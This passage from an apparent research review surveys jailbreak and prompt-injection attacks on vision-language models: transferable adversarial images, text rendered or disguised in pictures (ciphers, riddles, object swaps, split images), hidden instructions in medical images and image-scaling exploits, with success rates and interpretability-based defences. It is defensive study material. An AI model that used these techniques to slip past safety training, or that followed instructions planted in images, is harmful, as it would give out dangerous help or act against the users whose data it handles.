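| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the effect came from the wording. On the other three targets, the image added between 28 and 62 points, a large effect on models it was not optimised for. One of these, GLM-4.1V, comes from a different developer. Many of the answers were poor, though. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing an answer is, the average was 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V, compared with 0.02 for both without an attack.

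Cui and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed in turn. Without the restrictions on the image, it still succeeded on 63.3% of requests on the surrogate, but the average on the four other models was about 30%, hardly more than the 26% from the wording alone. With the restrictions but the ordinary loss, that average rose to 40%, and with the full method it reached 58%. This is good evidence for overfitting, and it supports Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier suspicion that an unrestricted image has too much freedom.

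The older panda attack by Qi and colleagues is a poor test of transfer here, because it succeeded on only 0.4% of requests even on the surrogate, the model it was optimised for. It averaged 5.6% on the other models, slightly below the 6.0% without an attack. UMK, another older method, which optimises an image and a piece of text together, is a better comparison. It succeeded on 70.0% of requests on the surrogate but only 5.2% on the other models, so it did fail to transfer.

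The restricted images also contained shapes resembling letters, whereas the unrestricted ones had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because nearly all VLMs learn to read text in pictures. If so, the attack transfers partly because its images are closer to the readable ones that people make without a surrogate model. The shapes do not form sentences, however, so the images still count as optimised.

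### Transfer to commercial models

UltraBreak had a much smaller effect on commercial models. Cui and colleagues tested it on three of the smaller ones, leaving out the most harmful requests to avoid ethical problems and account bans. Success rose from 26.0% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0% to 16.0% on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests, so each increase would be five to seven more harmful answers. Success rose on all three models, so there is probably some transfer, but it is hard to say how much. UMK did almost as well as UltraBreak on GPT-4.1-nano, at 37.8%.

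On larger models, the effect disappeared. The success rate on GPT-5 was 24% without the attack and 26% with it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute this to the size difference between these models and the surrogate. When they varied the sizes of open Qwen models, larger surrogates and smaller targets generally gave better transfer. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the surrogate in design, training data and safety training, and this experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of those differences.

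Attacks that make a model misidentify what a picture shows have transferred far better. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that commercial models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and the attack also worked on models from the Claude and Gemini families. They had no access to these models' weights and used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates, with no language model attached.

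Earlier attacks of this kind were much less reliable. AttackVLM (2023) used CLIP and a related model as surrogates and found that imitating the encoding of a target picture worked better than imitating that of a target caption. Another attack from the same year succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard. Li and colleagues examined failed attempts with such methods and found that the commercial models often gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". On Gemini 2.0, this happened in 45% to 76% of the failed attempts, depending on the method. The models had detected something unusual in the image but could not identify the intended picture.

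The improved attack, M-Attack, works on a different random part of the photograph at each step, so details of the target picture build up in many places. An attack that matched the two whole pictures came closer to the target as measured by the surrogates, but transferred worst to the commercial models. This looks like the same overfitting that Cui and colleagues found with jailbreaks, since in both cases the image that scored best on the surrogate was not the one that worked on other models.

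The 90% figure is not directly comparable to a jailbreak success rate, because Li and colleagues measured whether the model's description matched the target picture. They did this partly by looking for keywords, which a description that mixed both pictures could also contain. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The images that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues made in 2026 also worked on commercial models.

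### Does changing what a model sees transfer more easily?

An optimised image appears to work on another model when it imitates something recognisable, such as a dog. A plausible reason is that different vision encoders learn from huge collections of captioned photographs, so they have to agree roughly on what a dog or a famous face looks like. An image altered to contain enough dog-like detail can exploit this agreement, and the language model then describes a dog as usual. Those collections contain nothing equivalent to a picture that means "stop refusing". An optimiser can find such a picture for a particular model, but other models have had no reason to learn the same response to it.

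Optimised images can fail to transfer even when the attack asks for nothing that a model would refuse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two VLMs at once for attacks other than jailbreaks, and these images did not transfer to another model either. Those attacks still had to control the exact text of the answer. Transfer seems to depend on whether the attack only has to change what the picture appears to show, or has to steer the language model through a projector that differs from one VLM to the next.

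The two lines of research also differ in ways that make transfer easier for attacks that cause false descriptions. Li and colleagues could make a separate altered image for each target picture, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that worked with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues list this difference among the possible reasons why some studies find transfer and others don't, and say it is unclear which reason matters most. None of these studies ran a fair comparison, which would use the same surrogates, target models and limits on the image, and change only the goal of the attack.

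## Tests on commercial models with images that carry a readable request

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can give it a picture whose words, objects or layout carry the harmful request, and rely on the model to interpret it. This requires no gradients and no surrogate model on which to optimise an image that might not transfer, so researchers can test such attacks directly on commercial models.

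### The model reads the picture correctly

These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used for classifiers. They are not made by slightly altering an original image, so a perturbation budget does not apply, and the model reads the request correctly, as a person would. The model fails by complying with a harmful request that it would have refused if the user had typed it.

Defences that stop a model from misreading images therefore don't help against these attacks. A hardened vision encoder may still recognise a baseball player in an altered image that an ordinary encoder mistakes for one of a man in a wheelchair, but it will read a harmful request just as reliably.

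### How the early attacks fare on current models

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early attack, displays the request as text in an image. Gong, Ran and colleagues expected this to work because VLMs had learned to follow written instructions in pictures, and because the training that connected images to the language model had matched images and text by meaning without teaching the model to refuse. MM-SafetyBench, a set of tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), uses generated pictures related to the request, its key words displayed as text, or both. HADES, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), adds an image optimised with PGD, so it is only partly a readable-image attack.

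Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested all three on six recent models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They made five attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a clear and usable answer. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. The MM-SafetyBench row is for pictures combined with text.

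| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 44.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 60.8 | 32.0 |

The early attacks now mostly fail on GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models, but FigStep still worked on nearly half the requests on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the newer visual attacks in the same study did as well on that model. The results are also hard to predict, even within a model family. FigStep did far better on the larger of the two Qwen models, while MM-SafetyBench did better on the smaller one.

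Other tests also show that current models usually refuse when a single picture plainly contains the harmful content. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) sent whole harmful images to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout. Success rates ranged from 3.0% to 17.8% across three collections of images. MML, a single-image attack that scrambles the displayed text, did only slightly better on GPT-5.2, succeeding 11.2% of the time compared with 8.8% for plain images from the same collection.

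*A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between developers. Under attacks that combined images and text, GPT-5.2 answered safely 97.24% of the time. On one of the benchmarks, VLJailbreakBench, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro did so only about 60% of the time. Some of these attacks also used role-play or several rounds of conversation, so the images don't account for all of the failures. Models also had trouble with memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge. Scores on these fell as low as 44%, although nobody had designed the pictures as jailbreaks. Models often gave dangerous details while presenting their answers as neutral analysis of the picture.

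### Four ways to disguise a request

Azulay and colleagues designed four attacks that make the model infer the request. In all four, the text sent with the image mentions nothing harmful.

In a visual cipher, the attacker writes the request in symbols and supplies a picture that explains what each symbol means. In object replacement, a harmless object such as a banana takes the place of a dangerous one in a scene, and the surroundings make clear what it replaced. Text replacement does the same with a word on a familiar book cover, film poster or sign. A visual riddle is an analogy in pictures whose solution is the missing part of the request.

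Three language models classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The researchers used the majority score, or the lowest of the three if all the judges disagreed. Only full compliance counted as success. These rules should keep the success rates conservative, although two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also tested and so helped to grade their own answers.

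The researchers also built text versions of the attacks, with object replacement and text replacement sharing one version. The next table gives the percentage of requests on which each version succeeded. One figure is missing from the paper and comes from the project's results page.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
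| Cipher in text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Cipher in images | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Replacement in text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Object replaced in an image | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Word replaced in an image | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Riddle in text | 39.6 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Riddle in images | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |

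No model resisted every attack. GPT-5.2 came closest, with no visual attack succeeding on more than 14.4% of requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the cipher that almost always worked on Gemini 3 Flash, but it was much more vulnerable to object and word replacement. A developer who tested it only with ciphers would have considered it fairly safe.

The rates also depend on how many chances the attacker gets. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests at the first attempt and 40.9% within five. A user who wants a harmful answer can easily try again, so the higher figure is more relevant to jailbreaks. For the riddle attack, the researchers kept up to three riddles for each hidden concept and counted a success if any combination worked, so a request with four hidden concepts could have up to 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The riddle attack therefore had more chances than the other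 attacks, but it still did worse than the cipher on most models.

Successful answers varied a lot in how harmful they were. One of the paper's examples for Gemini 3 Flash is a plan for smuggling a bomb through an airport. Its example for GPT-5.2 is a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which all three judges scored as full compliance despite a disclaimer. Many programmers could name those tools, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how dangerous the answers were.

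### What the text versions isolate

In the visual cipher, the model receives a coded message as a picture and is told to decode it and act on it. Either the decoding or the picture might keep the model from refusing. The text cipher uses the same requests, split into words in the same way, with the same kind of instructions, but the coded message and its key are ordinary text. The difference between the two success rates therefore measures what the picture contributes.

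On Claude Haiku 4.5, the text cipher succeeded on 10.7% of requests and the visual cipher on 40.9%, so using an image raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points. These percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, which would mean 17 and 65 successes. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result was different on Gemini 3 Flash, where the visual cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests and the text cipher, which served as the control, on 89.3%. Most of the failure therefore had nothing to do with images. The two ciphers' success rates were within three percentage points of each other on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Qwen models. Averaged over all six models, the visual cipher succeeded on 55.8% of requests and the text cipher on 48.8%, but without Claude Haiku 4.5 the averages are 58.8% and 56.4%.

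Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful requests in pictures, and they call the failure systematic. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this conclusion well. The full table supports it less, because the visual version worked better than the text version in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and the riddles worked better as text on every model. On Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen models, safety training didn't stop the text cipher either, so there was little protection to carry over.

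Some of the low success rates for visual attacks may come from models failing to solve the puzzle. The researchers found that models misunderstood visual riddles more often than written ones, and they warn that these attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. The comparison would then underestimate the risk from images. But better models may also have better safety training, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was far harder to attack with a cipher than Gemini 3 Flash.

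The text control also matches the image attack more closely for the cipher than for the other attacks. The text version of object replacement uses sentences about the harmful concept with a harmless word in its place, and these sentences may give stronger or weaker clues than a scene does. A difference between the text and image rates could therefore come from the clues as well as from the switch to images.

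Even the cipher comparison doesn't establish why Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as it did. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests in a way that works poorly for anything it reads in a picture. It may also have learned to distrust unusual text codes in particular, since researchers had published jailbreaks that used them before the model existed. In the second case, a new kind of text puzzle might work as well as a picture, and the model did comply with 39.6% of the written riddles. Only measurements inside the model could distinguish between these explanations, and Claude's weights are not public.

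### Pictures in pieces

Rashid and colleagues disguised requests by cutting a harmful picture into several pieces and sending them as separate images. No piece looks very harmful by itself, but a model that puts them together can see what the picture showed. They used 75 photographs of things such as weapons and drugs, 300 violent or explicit images from Reddit, and 1,000 examples from JailbreakV-28K, a benchmark in which a caption under the picture usually contains the harmful part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

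Each cell in the table gives the success rate for the whole picture, then for the pieces produced by the most effective way of dividing it.

| Model | JailbreakV-28K | Weapons, drugs and similar | Violent or explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 → 41.9 | 9.3 → 37.3 | 3.0 → 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 → 45.6 | 14.6 → 44.0 | 5.3 → 39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.5 → 50.5 | 13.3 → 54.6 | 15.6 → 55.0 |
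| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8 → 62.9 | 15.3 → 70.6 | 14.0 → 67.0 |

The increases are large on every model, including GPT-5.2, which had resisted most of the other readable-image attacks. Its 97.24% safe rate in Ma and colleagues' tests clearly does not extend to attacks those tests left out. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their figures don't show exactly how much more effective the split pictures are. In the last column, success meant getting a toxic caption for a violent or explicit photograph, which is less serious than getting instructions for making a weapon.

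The attack depends on the model understanding the pieces. When the researchers cut the pictures into more pieces, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout often produced nonsense, and the attack's success rate against each fell below 10%. It also dropped sharply when the pieces were in the wrong order. An attack that worked by fooling the models' vision should not have failed when the models could no longer make sense of the picture.

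Rashid and colleagues attribute the result to how VLMs process images and how they are trained. The vision encoder processes each piece separately, and only the language model combines them. General training includes many tasks with several images, so models learn to combine them. The researchers argue that safety training mostly uses whole images, so models don't learn to refuse when the harm appears only once the pieces are combined.

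They tested this on Llama 4 Scout with 500 harmful examples. The number and layout of the pieces stayed the same, and so did the total harmful content, but the researchers varied whether that content was all in one piece or spread across them. They compared how likely the model was to give a fixed refusal and a fixed agreeable answer, using the formula

refusal score = eʳ / (eʳ + eᶜ),

where r and c are the average log probabilities per token of the refusal and the agreeable answer. A score above 0.5 means that the model favours the refusal. The score was about 0.83 when the harm was in one piece and 0.44 when it was spread out. But when the researchers asked a neutral question about what the pieces showed together, the model still identified the harmful subject more than 90% of the time. It had become less inclined to refuse without losing much of its ability to recognise the picture.

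This is a better test than comparing whole and divided pictures, because every version consisted of pieces. However, it directly supports the explanation only for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers could not inspect how OpenAI or Google had trained their models, so the claim about missing safety examples remains a plausible guess for those models.

The basic attack is easy to block with software that recognises neighbouring pieces and joins them before the model sees them. This filter cut the success rate to slightly above that for whole pictures, and the remaining gap was partly due to the 3.75% of divided pictures it missed. Rashid and colleagues then used gradients to get past the filter with images that look whole, so the later parts of their study belong with the optimised images. They report that their attack transfers to commercial models better than earlier optimised-image attacks.

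### Instructions planted in someone else's image

The request in an image-borne prompt injection has to be readable to the model but easy for the honest user to miss. Very small or faint text can be enough. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection with medical images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers. The 594 simulated attacks placed an instruction to overlook the disease in the prompt, in the image or in an earlier image.

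The share of cancers missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Hiding the text with low contrast made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it lowered Claude 3 Opus's miss rate from 69% with conspicuous text to 14%, perhaps because the model could not read the faint version. Instructions to behave ethically reduced successful attacks only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 64.8% to 27.8%.

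All four models date from 2024, and even without planted text they missed so many obvious cancers that no hospital should have relied on them. Every image contained a tumour, so the experiment could not test whether planted text would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, placed misleading text in 100 short surgical video clips. When the text stayed on screen throughout, average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL. False text about bleeding made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%.

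In these bleeding tests, the planted text was a false statement rather than a command, so a model could go wrong by believing it. When the researchers asked models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict, those intermediate answers also became less accurate. The researchers concluded that the text disrupts perception. The intermediate answers are weak evidence of that, because a model that had already accepted the false label could write them to match it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the text did not fit the video, so at least in those cases it had read both correctly.

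The text can also be absent from the version of the image that the user sees. Many products shrink large pictures before sending them to the model. The simplest method keeps some pixels and discards the rest, so when an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, one pixel in 16 determines the whole result. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but weight some more heavily. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), Trail of Bits used these methods to make pictures that look harmless at full size but display instructions anyone can read once the software has shrunk them. A program computes the pixels, as for an adversarial example, but the attack exploits the resizing software rather than the neural network.

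In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and another company's product, Genspark. The calendar theft relied on a configuration that let the tool act through outside services without asking the user first. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. Confirmation also protects against other kinds of injection, because it doesn't depend on finding the hidden instruction.

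Filters that search images for text can also miss commands that contain no words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles that an agent can interpret as commands. In one, a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for the programmer's exercise "print hello world". The browser maker Brave found that nearly invisible commands in screenshots could also get past text filters, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

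The weakest evidence of this kind is a press release from DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks. DeepKeep announced a vulnerability it calls InkJect, in which a coding assistant reads hidden instructions from an image in a public code repository. In its example, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. The attack is plausible, but DeepKeep says only that success rates varied, so readers can't tell how often it works. DeepKeep also claims that little more than one academic paper has covered this kind of attack, which is wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried hiding instructions in images in 2023, and Clusmann and colleagues had measured the effect of faint text on commercial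 models more than a year before the announcement.

Case reports like these show that a complete attack is possible, from the image to the theft of calendar data. They can't show how often criminals attempt it, because the researchers staged the attacks and nobody counted real attempts. They also don't give a typical success rate, because they tend to describe demonstrations that worked, on settings the researchers chose. The medical studies do report success rates, but for simulated attacks in which the attacker already had access to the images.

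### Tests by the developers

Developers can run larger tests, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI says that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. The description does not mention ciphers, riddles or divided pictures, so a good result is better evidence about plain requests than about disguised ones. OpenAI also reports stronger resistance to jailbreaks in general, so the rates for GPT-5.2 may not apply to its newest model.

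The published figures for prompt injection are more detailed, but they don't isolate images. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% when the company's improved safeguards were added. Software around the model can therefore provide much of a product's protection, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

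Results for agents that operate a graphical interface are probably closer to image-borne injection, since these agents often work from screenshots. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach about 95% after 15 attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁵). The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios were far easier to attack than others.

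Newer models have done much better on the developers' own tests. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 5 covered malicious use of computer-operating agents and resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI says that resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. At that rate, about two in a thousand attempts would succeed, though the rate for instructions inside images could be higher or lower.

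## Measurements inside the model: why an image weakens refusal

Adding a picture to a harmful request can make a VLM comply even if the picture shows nothing. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a blank image raised the success rate of openly harmful HADES requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. Researchers can look for the reason in an open model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. They usually record these activations at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

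This work has produced two explanations. One is that the model fails to detect that a request is harmful once an image is present. The other is that it still detects the harm, but the image shifts its internal state from refusal towards compliance.

### Evidence that the model misses the harm

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that developed GCG) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B on a set of safe and unsafe requests, first with related pictures and then with a caption in place of each picture. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether a request is safe.

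In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate with captions but only about 65% accurate with pictures, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained probes on the captioned requests and tested them on the ones with pictures, the probes labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

The strongest part of this evidence is that a probe trained on requests with pictures reached only 65%. If pictures moved all the activations by the same amount, this probe could adjust to the move and reach 90% again. Since it didn't, pictures seem to both blur the difference between safe and unsafe requests and make unsafe ones look safer.

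Zou and colleagues then measured which way the pictures moved the activations. They found the direction from unsafe to safe by subtracting the average activation for unsafe captioned requests from the average for safe ones. They used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the shift caused by the picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for requests that jailbroke the model and below 0.2 for requests the model refused. Blank images also moved the activations towards the safe side, so part of the effect comes from the presence of an image rather than its content.

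Their defence, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along this direction. It lowered FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%, as measured by counting refusal phrases. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, hardly changed (30.5 before, 30.4 after). But ShiftDC calculates the shift by comparing the picture with a caption, and the correction moves the model's activations to exactly the position along the safe–unsafe direction that the captioned request would have produced. The result therefore shows that the language model can respond to harm described in a caption, but not that it had detected the same harm in the picture.

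Guo, Jiao and colleagues (*The VLLM Safety Paradox*, 2024) tested a rival explanation, that training on images makes the language model forget how to refuse. They plotted the internal features of safe and unsafe instructions for three LLaVA models and for the language models they were built on. The two groups were separate in the original language models. After image training, they stayed mostly separate when the input was only text but overlapped when it included images. Forgetting should have caused an overlap without images too, so it is probably not the main reason refusal weakens.

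When images are included, the overlap is weaker evidence that the models missed the harm. For those plots, Guo and colleagues averaged the features over all text and image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 vectors, so the words of a 30-token request make up about 5% of the average. The VLGuard dataset pairs each safe image with both a safe and a harmful instruction, so the same picture dominates both averages, and they will look alike even if the model understood both instructions. The researchers call their explanation tentative.

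### Evidence that it recognises the harm

Wei and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B using requests whose text was openly harmful. They combined 7,290 harmful examples from HADES and MM-SafetyBench with 3,000 ordinary ones, and divided the harmful examples into those each model refused and those it answered.

In all three models, the internal representations of harmless requests, refused harmful requests and jailbreaks occupied separate regions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main axis of variation separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the next separated refusals from jailbreaks. Probes could tell the three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The model therefore still represented jailbreaks as harmful, but differently from the requests it refused.

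A probe could have separated harmless from harmful requests by their style, because the harmless ones came from LLaVA's own training conversations and the harmful ones came from benchmarks full of generated pictures and displayed keywords. This is less of a problem for the separation between refusals and jailbreaks, which both came from the same benchmarks.

Many of the jailbreak answers also contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected some harm. Wei and colleagues counted these warnings by searching for phrases, some of which are very general. For example, "it is essential to" also matches a line in their own example where the model advises a hacker to cover their tracks. That answer ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal, so some of the warnings are real, but the count is probably too high.

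### Finding the shift and removing it

The group's defence, JRS-Rem, needs a direction that leads from refusal to jailbreak. To find it, the researchers took 50 refused and 50 answered requests from HADES, keeping only cases on which a keyword rule and two judge models agreed. For each layer, they averaged the activations of each group and computed

d = (μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal) / ‖μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal‖,

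where μ is a group's average and the division gives d a length of 1.

When a new request arrives, the software runs the model once with the image and once without it. If the activations are h with the image and h₀ without it, the image has moved them by h − h₀. The part of this movement that points towards jailbreak is

s = (h − h₀) · d.

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole movement, the software replaces h with

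h − s·d.

It does this only while the model generates the first token of its answer. This is enough, which fits the earlier evidence that refusals depend heavily on their opening words.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows what the correction does. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activations are (1, 1) without the image and (6, 1) with it. The image has moved them by (5, 0), so

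s = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.

This is 0.6 times the length of the movement, well above the threshold, so the corrected activations are

(6, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, −1.4).

The model's activation now has the same component along d as it had with the text alone, because (4.2, −1.4) · d and (1, 1) · d both equal 1.4. The rest of the image's effect remains, so the model can still use the picture.

The table gives results before and after the correction. The first two numeric columns are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, using pictures that combine a generated scene with displayed keywords. The last two are scores on ordinary tasks, measured with MM-Vet and ScienceQA (a set of school science questions).

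| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 32.1 → 31.6 | 64.0 → 64.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 62.7 → 62.7 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 39.5 → 38.3 | 81.4 → 81.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 → 2.8 | 20.6 → 3.7 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 80.4 → 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 | 57.6 → 56.4 | 83.8 → 83.8 |
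| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 54.5 → 54.1 | 86.8 → 85.3 |

The correction greatly reduced attack success on the older models and lowered the score on each ordinary test by at most 1.5 points. But even without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 2.4% of the HADES requests. Adding a picture to an openly harmful request rarely stops this newer model from refusing, so there is much less to explain or correct.

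### Does the shift cause the jailbreak?

Wei and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by editing the activations while leaving the text and image unchanged. Subtracting half of s·d lowered the success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and subtracting all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. An edit of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. They also added a shift typical of successful jailbreaks to the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused. The model then complied with 79.9% of those requests, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

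This is good evidence that moving the activations along d changes whether LLaVA refuses, but weaker evidence about why images move them that way. The researchers built d from the difference between answered and refused requests, so a push along it should produce answers whatever caused the original jailbreaks. The random direction is also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. The cause could still lie in the encoder, the projector or the training data.

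The content of the picture seems to matter. When the researchers added less noise to the HADES pictures, leaving more of the harmful scene visible, both the shift and the success rate rose. HADES also includes five generated pictures for each request, and the ones that matched the text more closely produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks. These are correlations, but the second comparison held the text constant, so differences between requests can't explain that result.

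The group also attacked its own defence with full knowledge of how it worked, optimising a patch that covered the top quarter of the picture, with a penalty for any shift large enough to trigger the correction. At best, the patch succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for a patch made without regard to the defence. This was a poor test of the defence because the attack was weak to begin with. On the undefended model, the patch succeeded on 79 of the 100 requests, while ordinary HADES pictures had succeeded 84.9% of the time in the main test.

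### Harm in the words or only in the picture

Wei and colleagues argue that the evidence for a failure of perception comes from unsuitable data. In many of those tests, the harm appears only in the picture. For example, a request to demonstrate how to hack into personal devices becomes a request to demonstrate "this activity", with a picture of hacking. If the model complies, the cause could be the vaguer wording rather than the image. Fraud and breaches of privacy are also much harder to show clearly in a picture than a bomb is.

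Zou and colleagues' design partly addresses both objections, because they kept the wording the same and changed only whether the model received a picture or a caption. A VLM wrote the captions after being told to describe each picture in light of the request, so any harm they mentioned must have been recoverable from the picture and the request together. However, that instruction may have made the harm more explicit in the captions than in the pictures. The objection also doesn't fully apply to Guo and colleagues' work, since VLGuard includes openly harmful instructions paired with harmless images.

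Both explanations could be right, but for different attacks. If the user types a harmful request and adds a picture, the words alone identify the harm, and the model appears to detect it. If the harm is only in the picture, the model has to infer it, and the probes' 65% accuracy suggests that it often doesn't mark the request as harmful.

ShiftDC partly tests this, because it corrects how harmful the request appears to the model. If the model has already detected the harm, the correction should have little effect. When Wei and colleagues applied it to openly harmful HADES requests, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell only from 84.9% to 72.9%, as their explanation predicts. On ShareGPT4V-7B, it fell from 71.7% to 26.5%, which is harder to reconcile with the model having already detected the harm.

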